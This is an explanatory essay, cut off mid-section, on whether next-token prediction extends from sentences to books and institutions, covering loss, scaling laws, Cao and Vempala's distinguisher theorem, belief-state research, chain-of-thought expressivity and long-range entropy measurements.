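# Next-token prediction as a route to general reasoning: does the argument extend from sentences to books to institutions?

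## What is the argument that predicting the next token leads to general reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first trained their language models to predict what comes next in a text. Some researchers hold that this training, with enough text and a large enough model, teaches general reasoning, because people reason as they write and a model cannot predict their writing well without doing something similar. The extension argument builds on this with a bolder claim that if the method works for sentences, it should eventually work for books, which are longer, and for the still longer records that projects, organisations and markets leave.

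### Tokens, loss and context length

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word tends to be a single token, while a rare one may take three or four. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023), a model might give "Berlin" the highest probability after "the capital of Germany is".

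Researchers score such predictions by their loss, and a lower loss is better. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 1/2 and the text continues with "Berlin", the loss is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/8 it would be 3 bits, and at certainty it would be 0. If the author wrote "the capital of Germany is lovely", the loss is high, even though "Berlin" was a sensible guess. The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens. For example, if the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2, 0 and 3 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per token.

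During training, the computer makes a prediction, calculates the loss, changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) explain in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, nobody has to label the data, since the next word of the text is the right answer. Researchers then measure the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

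To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. A model's context length is how much preceding text it can use, which *AI Safety 101* describes as a limit on short-term memory. A model with a context length of one page would have to predict the last line of a novel from the last page alone.

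### Pretraining and what comes after it

Next-token prediction on a fixed body of text is the first and largest stage of training, known as pretraining. A model with no further training is called a base model. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with NVIDIA head Jensen Huang, Sutskever says that a base model predicts how a random piece of internet text would continue, given its beginning. If a person types in a question, the model may respond with a list of similar questions, because a web page could plausibly continue that way.

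Developers turn a base model into an assistant with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a test with a definite answer or from people's preferences. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes how testers compared pairs of responses for ChatGPT and a separate network learned from their choices to grade the model's outputs. Sutskever told Huang in March 2023 that this stage taught the model no new knowledge and only communicated what people wanted it to be. Developers had not yet used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models in mathematics and programming.

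### The extension argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A model can predict any text one token at a time.
2. To predict text well, a model has to represent whatever produced the text: the people who wrote it, what they knew, and the events they were writing about.
3. Prediction improves with scale, meaning more data, larger models and more computing power.
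4. Longer structures are longer sequences. A book is a long run of tokens, and so is the full record of a project or a company.
5. Therefore the same method, at sufficient scale, reaches projects, organisations and markets.

This argument does not appear to have a founding paper. Premise 1 is ordinary probability theory. In the four-token example above, the probability of the whole passage is the product of the four numbers, which is 1/64. Well-known advocates state premises 2 and 3 explicitly. Premise 4 and the conclusion are largely reconstructed from various people's remarks about other kinds of data and about longer tasks.

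### Premise 2: from prediction to understanding

Early evidence came from a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The New Atlantis recounts that the model learned to tell happy reviews from angry ones, although nobody had trained it for that task, because a review's mood helps predict its wording. Sutskever told Huang that this result, which came before the first GPT model, influenced OpenAI's thinking a good deal.

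The fullest early statement of the premise is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen. It was a response to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. Gwern explains what he calls the pretraining thesis by describing what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words takes it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time but then contradicts itself, for example by describing a living character as dead.

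Mistakes of that kind barely change a model's average loss. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing of gender and guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit there, which adds about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Confusing the living with the dead adds far less to the average, since the occasions for it are rarer. Gwern puts human performance at roughly 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than models at the time. He attributes the gap to causality, common sense, logic, and the ability to keep track of a dozen scheming dinner guests, and concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". On this view, the last small improvements in prediction require the most intelligence.

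Before GPT-3, he found the thesis logically impeccable but unconvincing, like a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but training might not get near one. Learning the subtle signals might take more text than exists, or a model might spend all its capacity on surface facts. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving along the forecast curve.

Sutskever gave his best-known illustration in the conversation with Huang on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. He described a detective novel with an intricate plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. Sutskever said that the better the model predicts that word, the better it has understood the book. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that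 compresses the text well learns a representation of the process behind it. Researchers call such a representation a world model when it can be used to answer new questions about the things the data describe.

Sutskever made the point in general terms, without the detective, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 March. He said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He held that a model could deduce from next-token prediction the thoughts, feelings and ideas that shape what people write, and concluded that a predictor might surpass the people it learned from. He was more guarded about premise 3. The scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss falls with scale, describe only how well a model predicts words, and he called the link between that and reasoning real but complicated. He also thought the method as it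 stood would probably not quite be the final form of human-level AI. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he dated an "age of scaling" to roughly 2020 to 2025 and expected an age of research to follow, according to the summary *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a student who asks an old physics professor a question. The professor thinks in silence before answering, and a transcript of the exchange ends up on the internet. They argue that to predict an answer it hasn't seen before, a model must work out what the professor would have thought during the silence, and so must be able to do physics at least as well as the professor. This is harder than predicting the ending of the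 detective novel, because a fair detective story contains the clues to its ending, whereas most of what the professor draws on isn't in the transcript.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the reasoning behind these examples the compression hypothesis, which has two steps. First, a model that predicts unseen text well cannot have memorised it, so it must have found a compact summary of the regularities in its training data. Researchers then infer that the most compact summary is something like a simulation of the world that produced the data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also distinguish two forms of the scaling hypothesis, which helps to separate premises 2 and 3. The weak form is only that loss falls along a predictable curve as computing power grows. The strong form adds that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Premise 3 is the weak form, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect a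 lower loss to an ability.

### From sentences to institutions

Premise 4 combines a claim about kinds of data with a claim about length. The first has some direct support in the literature. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses "token" for an element of any sequence, whether a word, an energy price or the load on a call centre, but leaves open how far the success with text will carry over. Netflix now trains transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on viewing histories, Stripe on payments and Google DeepMind on weather patterns, as Chicago Booth's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?* reports, and trading firms train them on financial data. The claim about length, that going from a paragraph to a company's records is like going from a short text to a long one, has to be reconstructed.

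In the June 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came close to making the whole argument from sentences to institutions (Kaplan, 2025). He summarised the training of current models as next-word prediction followed by reinforcement learning, and said that both improve predictably with scale. He then turned to the time horizon of AI agents, which the research organisation METR had found to be doubling about every seven months. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kaplan followed the trend from minutes and hours to weeks and years, and then to millions of models that together "do the work that whole human organizations can do". Like the extension argument, his starts with next-word prediction and ends close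 to institutions, but it gets there through longer tasks, without claiming that an organisation is a long text, and it gives reinforcement learning as large a role as next-word prediction.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar ladder in 2023. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that does better at most kinds of mental work than the majority of specialists would if they had time t for each task. The definition sets no limit on the system's own time.

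| Time the experts get | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | questions about a short passage, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | exams, short articles, most tasks in office jobs |
| 1 day | negotiating a deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising a large project, making a scientific discovery |
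| 1 year | nearly everything |

In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be at one second and close to one minute. He extended the scale to groups, including whole organisations, by defining a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any n people working together for time t. He ranked tasks by time partly because staying coherent is hard and a model drifts further from its training data the longer it works. A reader objected that time alone is not enough to rank tasks. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but only the design requires building up concepts that no text contains. Ngo agreed that AI systems would not master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected them to do so closer together than one would think without the framework.

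### Predicting an organisation and doing its work

Ngo and Kaplan rank systems by the work they can do, while Gwern and Sutskever, in premise 2, discuss how well a model predicts. With text, predicting well lets a model do the work, because a model that can predict what a good mathematician would write next can also write the proof. This doesn't hold for an organisation, because predicting its records doesn't do the work they describe. A model might read every email and invoice of a supermarket chain up to September and forecast its October sales report to the last digit without selling any groceries.

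Predicting the chain's decisions and running it well also have different measures of success. If the managers habitually order too much bread, a good predictor forecasts those excessive orders, and its loss would rise if it forecast sensible ones. A system that ran the bakery well would order less, so its orders would poorly predict what the managers would have done. Even the "Believer", who defends scaling in the dialogue essay *Will scaling work?*, calls next-token loss almost completely unrelated to the tasks people want AI agents to do in the economy.

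Literal next-token prediction already exists for markets on a small scale. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial streams of messages from an order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell. Each message becomes a few tokens, and the models learn to predict what traders will send next. Someone still has to add a rule that turns the forecast into a decision about whether to buy.

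*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, by Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, gives a mathematical analysis of a player who uses a next-token model to predict an opponent's actions and chooses roughly the best response to each prediction. The model is trained on sequences of an opponent's actions. The player's regret is how far the results fall short of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and it depends on the training sequences. Some training sequences leave the player open to high regret against a hostile opponent, even when the model can use the entire history of play.

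## Does predicting each token well amount to predicting the whole text well?

Premise 1 of the extension argument, that a model can predict any text one token at a time, rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For three tokens:

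p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

Suppose a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 1/16 as the first token of a text, "bark" a probability of 1/4 after "Dogs", and "loudly" a probability of 1/2 after "Dogs bark". Multiplying these gives the text "Dogs bark loudly" a probability of 1/128. The next-token probabilities determine the probability of every text the model could produce in the same way. You can also recover the next-token probabilities from the probabilities of whole texts. If you add up the probabilities of all texts that begin "Dogs bark" and divide by the total for all texts that begin "Dogs", you get back the 1/4.

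A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding losses. The three tokens have losses of 4, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to 7 bits, the negative logarithm of their joint probability of 1/128. A lower next-token loss therefore means a better fit to whole documents, and the loss does not favour neighbouring words over distant ones.

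Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because writers are not fully predictable. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the preceding text is known. Over a text, these conditional entropies add up to the entropy of the whole text. A model's total loss is this entropy plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the true ones and is zero only if they are the same. For example, if texts of 1,000 tokens have an entropy of 2,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and a model's total loss is 2,010 nats, the divergence is 10 nats, or 0.01 nats per token. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.

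The compression hypothesis relies on a link between prediction and compression that is just as exact. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that any next-token model can be turned into a text compressor whose average code length exceeds the model's total loss by at most 2 bits. The reverse also holds if the compressed texts sort into the same order as the originals.

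### Cao and Vempala's theorem

These equalities don't account for the computation required or describe how a network with limited size and imperfect loss behaves over a sentence or a page. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) examines how well a network trained only to predict the next token reproduces the next k tokens.

They measure this with distinguishers, which are yes-or-no tests applied to a stretch of k tokens together with all the text before it. A distinguisher might check that brackets close or that a sum is right, and flag the failures. The model continues the opening of a real document for k tokens, and the distinguisher tests both that continuation and the k tokens that really followed. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document.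 If it flags 30% of the model's continuations and 5% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.25. The model is indistinguishable from its training text, at a tolerance of ε, if no distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage above ε.

A successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each flagged k-token continuation by e to the power of minus the advantage, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With an advantage of 0.25, the factor is about 0.78, and the share of flagged continuations falls from 30% to 25%. Because stretches of k tokens overlap, the correction can't apply to all of them at once. Cao and Vempala therefore divide the document into consecutive blocks of k tokens. They can do this from k different starting points, and they correct the blocks from the one where the distinguisher does best. They prove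 that this lowers the loss by at least the advantage squared divided by 4k, which is about 0.0016 nats per token for an advantage of 0.25 and k = 10. The chain rule turns the corrected block probabilities back into next-token probabilities, so the result is still a next-token model, and a somewhat larger network can compute it.

A developer can rule out a distinguisher with an advantage above ε without searching for one. Suppose the developer trains the best possible network of one size, then the best possible network of the next size up, and the loss falls by less than ε²/4k. If such a distinguisher existed for the smaller network, using it to correct that network would give one that fits within the larger size and has a loss lower by more than ε²/4k. The best network of the larger size is not that much better, so no such distinguisher exists. The loss can't fall by that amount at every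 size, because it starts at a finite value and never goes below zero. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range wide enough that, with at least 90% probability, the developer needs to try only two sizes.

Training that scores only the next token can achieve much more than the chain rule implies. It can produce a model that passes every test of grammar or arithmetic that a small network could run on k tokens, even though the training never specifies those tests.

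The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward, whereas today's language models are mostly transformers. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size, but real training can fail to find a good predictor. It also assumes that this loss is measured on the true distribution of texts instead of a finite sample. The tests start from real text, so they don't cover a model that continues its own writing for far more than k tokens, where errors may compound.

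The theorem shows that a network of moderate size would be enough, but not that it could run in a practical amount of time. The bound on the network's size grows polynomially with k, roughly as k³ for distinguishers of a fixed size, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. The bound on its running time grows exponentially with k, because each correction goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ such continuations.

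### From a paragraph to a book

Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound, which holds for any kind of model. For documents of n tokens,

advantage ≤ √(k/(2n) × KL divergence)

For the example above, with documents of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 10 nats, the bound for k = 1 is the square root of 10/2,000, or about 0.07.

| Tokens tested at a time (k) | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
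| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 or more | no limit from the bound |

An advantage can't exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 at k = 200. From there on it gives no information.

For a book of 100,000 tokens with the same gap of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 1,000 nats, but n is also a hundred times larger, so the table stays the same. Sentences at the end of the book have the same guarantee as those at the beginning. However, the guarantee still covers only passages shorter than 200 tokens, about a long paragraph. For a test of the whole book, k equals n and the bound becomes the square root of half the divergence. For the bound to keep the advantage below 0.1, the divergence over the entire book would have to be below 0.02 nats, which requires a gap per token 50,000 times smaller. A model may do better than its bound, but a low average loss doesn't by itself guarantee a coherent book.

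A distinguisher with a short window can still catch long-range errors, because it also sees all the text before the window. With k = 20, it could detect that a character who died in chapter two has started speaking. But its advantage is averaged over all positions. If the model makes such a mistake at one position in a thousand, the advantage is about 0.001, and correcting these mistakes is guaranteed to lower the loss by only about 0.00000001 nats per token. A model's writing could therefore be almost indistinguishable from a novelist's by this measure and still contradict itself a hundred times in a book. Gwern made a similar argument about the average loss.

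### Belief states

To predict every token of a text as well as possible, a model has to keep track of everything earlier in the text that helps predict what comes later, including details that don't affect the very next token. This means it needs a belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) defines as a summary of the text so far that is as good as the text itself for predicting everything that follows.

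*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a string that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Imagine a predictor that knows the pattern but not where in it the string starts. If the string starts 01, the next digit must be the random one. If it starts 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is 1/2 in both cases. But if the next digit is 0, the digit after that must be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A predictor that treated the two beginnings alike would lose nothing on the third digit but would predict the fourth less well. So training a model to predict one token at a time can still reward it for keeping information that only becomes useful much later.

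Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on strings from simple sources with three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. A hidden state might be the position in a repeating pattern. For each string, they calculated the correct belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They found that a simple linear formula could recover this belief state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For one source, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal showed up in the activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which string.

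Their second source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next token would merge those states. In the trained network, distances between states closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The belief states were spread over several layers, so the match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined those layers' activations. They did not test how the network updates these belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later described how they are built by attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw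 on earlier tokens.

For natural language, a full belief state would be far too large for any network to store. A network could instead track different parts of the world separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into single tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10 in total, and the networks used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still tracked them separately at first, even though this lost some accuracy.

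The evidence from realistic text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden setting with eight values subtly steered its wording. From the activations of a small transformer trained on this text, Jerpelea could identify the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made. But a network trained on text in which the setting changed according to a different rule reached 52% on the same documents, so most of the result came from recognising the eight kinds of wording rather than from knowing how the setting changes. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief states without planting anything. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether they helped predict the next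 token, and an experiment that changed the model's activations supported only one of those five. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

A transformer may not need compact belief states. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training on next tokens doesn't guarantee that the final internal summary, from which the model makes its prediction, is a belief state. Teoh and colleagues explain that a transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so it has no particular reason to compress the past. It can look up only tokens within its context length. Teoh and colleagues add a second training goal, predicting the model's own next internal state, and prove that a model that fully achieves both goals has belief states.

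### Text that is easier to write than to predict

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that a computer can find them in a reasonable time. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Such texts are easy to produce, because a program can pick two primes, multiply them, and then write the sentence. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography depends on this being hard. If it is as hard as cryptographers assume, every efficient next-token model gets these texts almost entirely wrong once the numbers are long enough.

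Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, measured the effect with primes below 100,000. They trained the same transformer on 100 million multiplications, once with the factors before the product and once in reverse. A perfect predictor would have a total loss of 17.64 nats in either direction. The model reached 22.2 nats with the factors first and 30.2 with the product first. When the product came first, it gave the model less than one bit of information about the larger factor.

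The problem with prime numbers arises with any one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Mazor and colleagues prove that if such functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, a program can quickly generate texts on which every efficient next-token model has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length. Writing in a different order often solves the problem. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator that can insert tokens anywhere avoids it in the prime-number case by writing the factors first and then inserting the product in front of them.

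Sutskever's detective novel has a somewhat similar structure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the author may have chosen the murderer first and made up the clues afterwards, while the model has to infer the murderer from the clues. So a predictor may have to do more than the writer did. Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on chess games in two formats. One format put the moves first and the final position last, so the model could work out the position by following the moves. The other put the position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format was harder to predict, but the model learned more structure from it by the paper's measure. This supports premise 2, as long as the harder task is still feasible. In another experiment, the model had to infer missing digits of an input from the output of a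 hard-to-reverse calculation, and the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing digits.

Ordinary prose is far from these extremes. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models with a context length of 256 tokens to predict text either forwards or backwards. The loss was only 0.76% higher backwards than forwards for English, and 2.65% higher for French. The gap grew as they increased the context length from 16 to 512 tokens, so it may be larger for longer documents.

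Some questions about whole texts are hard to answer even when every next-token probability is easy to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". The model's next-token probabilities determine the answer, but calculating it exactly generally requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts with that ending. Generating many texts and counting those with that ending gives a good estimate unless the ending is very rare.

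### What written intermediate steps change

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of working out whether one town can be reached from another, given a long list of roads between towns. A transformer that has to answer immediately probably can't always do this, because the route may have more stages than the model has layers for.

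The limit changes if the model can write down intermediate steps first. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can continue from an earlier result instead of starting again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a problem that amounts to tracking five cups in a shell game through a long series of rearrangements to find where each one ends up. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this directly for arbitrarily long series, but it can if it writes down the order of the cups after each move.

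How much the steps help depends on how many there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) worked out much of this relationship, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys later results.

| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, a class known as TC⁰ |
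| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | among other things, anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise |
| a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | the class P, the yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently |
| unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which shows that a handful of steps adds very little.

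In the prime-factor example, writing out intermediate steps helps only with small numbers. A model could factor 49990139543 by writing out at most about 224,000 trial divisions. For a number with hundreds of digits, the known methods would take far more steps than any model could write. Intermediate steps give a model the power of an ordinary computer, and factoring such numbers is hard for ordinary computers too.

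Most reasoning depends heavily on intermediate steps, which human writing often leaves out. To predict the answer of Yudkowsky and Soares's physics professor directly, a model has to do the professor's silent thinking within its layers, but a model that writes out its reasoning first can take as many steps as it needs. The results in the table concern what some transformer could compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that they don't imply that training will teach a model to use the steps well, and suggests reinforcement learning as one possible way to teach this.

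## Does prediction keep improving with scale and with longer texts?

Premise 3 of the extension argument holds that prediction improves with scale, and scaling laws describe how. One of the best known, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Researchers train a series of small models, fit E, A, B, a and b to their losses, and use the formula to forecast the loss of a larger model. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. If a is 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

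The formula leaves out what a model can do at a given loss and how far back in a text it can find useful information. Extending the argument from sentences to books and institutions depends on both.

### From a lower loss to new abilities

A common objection in 2024 was that scaling laws predict only a lower loss. People who use a model care about what it can do, and no law guaranteed that new abilities would keep appearing as the loss fell. Sceptics added that a trend can end without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for years until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that going further cost too much. If a model can do only the kinds of task found in its training text, adding more text stops helping once the text includes every kind.

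Later work found that some abilities follow laws of their own. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left the loss out and fitted test results directly to the training budget. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. If Q is the share of correct answers and C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, their law is

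−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α differ from one benchmark to the next. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the results so that random guessing counts as zero.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log Q on some benchmark, where Q is the fraction of questions answered correctly. Accuracy that starts at 0.4% then rises to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% with successive increases. Someone who had seen only the first model might conclude that the ability was missing, and later that it had appeared suddenly, although one formula describes the whole curve.

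Krajewski and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to models trained with less compute and forecasting the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried the more common method, which forecasts the loss from the compute and then the accuracy from the loss. Its errors were about three times as large. Accuracy followed loss closely in their models, as premise 2 suggests, but small errors in the forecast loss grew in the second step.

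This answers only part of the objection. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to results at least 5 points better than guessing, so it can forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when a new one will appear. The law also depends on the training data. Models they trained only on general web pages stayed at chance level in mathematics and programming. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, although they note that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

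Loss seems to track ability closely when the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss on the same mix of data have similar abilities, regardless of size and even across architectures. But the relationship varies widely from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss can go with a worse result. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes forecasting benchmark results reliably as an open challenge. Post-training makes forecasting harder still, since it can change a model's results substantially at the same pretraining budget, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

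So premise 3 is well supported for loss and for abilities that smaller models already have to some degree. But the benchmarks behind these laws consist of short tasks, so they leave open whether prediction also keeps improving with longer texts.

### How much does distant text help?

If the next word depended only on the last paragraph, a model would learn nothing from a book that it couldn't learn from a pile of separate paragraphs. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this dependence by showing people a stretch of English and having them guess the next character. The better they guessed, the lower the conditional entropy had to be, meaning the uncertainty about the next character given the text before it. Shannon thought this entropy stopped falling at around 100 characters of context, so seeing more text would barely help.

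In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg looked at the same data and argued instead that the uncertainty about the next character keeps falling, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. The total information in a text would then grow only with the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long would contain 10 times as much information. In a long enough book, each new character would be almost completely predictable from what came before. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a more cautious modern version, in which the uncertainty falls slowly towards a level above zero. Whether that level is above zero remains an open question, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

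Language models can play Shannon's game with far more context than a person would tolerate. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured the loss of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on real texts at each context length. On web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, a hundred times further than Shannon's plateau. The curves for three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that they reflect the text more than the peculiarities of any one model. The loss on Wikipedia articles also kept falling. Poetry was harder to predict and its loss seemed to level off, but Scheibner and colleagues could measure it only up to 2,048 tokens. They could not tell whether the difference came from the poems or from the models' training data.

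About half of the improvement at long range came from tokens that the models could predict with near certainty once they had seen enough of the text. The share of such tokens kept growing as the context got longer. The other half came from a small gain on the remaining tokens.

Scheibner and colleagues confirmed the long-range dependence without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one character helps you predict the other. It drops steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remains over thousands. In the web pages, this remainder shrinks by only about a quarter when the distance grows tenfold. In Wikipedia, it is smaller and falls off faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

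They also followed one model through its training. Its loss soon came close to its final value at short context lengths but fell much more slowly at long ones, so the model learned to use distant text last. A developer who stopped training early would get a model that writes good sentences but makes poor use of earlier pages.

These measurements partly support premise 4, but ten thousand characters is only about 1,700 words, or 2% of a long novel. It is also unclear how the distant text helps the models. They could be using specific earlier details, as a reader of Sutskever's detective novel connects a clue to a culprit. Or they could be estimating the text's general features, such as its topic, its author's habits and its typical vocabulary, more and more precisely. In that case, the early pages would help even if nothing in them was specifically connected to the next sentence. Scheibner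 and colleagues consider both explanations. They calculate that under the second one, the uncertainty left once the model knows these general features would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character, because the curve has not levelled off.

A loss that keeps falling with context length doesn't by itself show that a model follows a plot or an argument. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, reproduced the shape of the loss curves with a theory of randomly generated grammars, which have rules but no meaning. In this theory, the slow decline comes from growing certainty about which grammar produced the text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) compared natural languages with artificial sequences from random networks in which some parts change much more slowly than others. The dependence between symbols faded with distance at about the same rate in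 both.

### How much more data does a longer reach take?

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why long-range structure takes so much training. The connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and a model needs more data to tell a weaker connection from coincidence.

The argument starts with two measurements. The correlation between tokens that are n tokens apart fades as 1/n^β. The conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens falls towards its limit as 1/n^γ. The exponents β and γ are properties of the text, and different types of model gave nearly the same γ.

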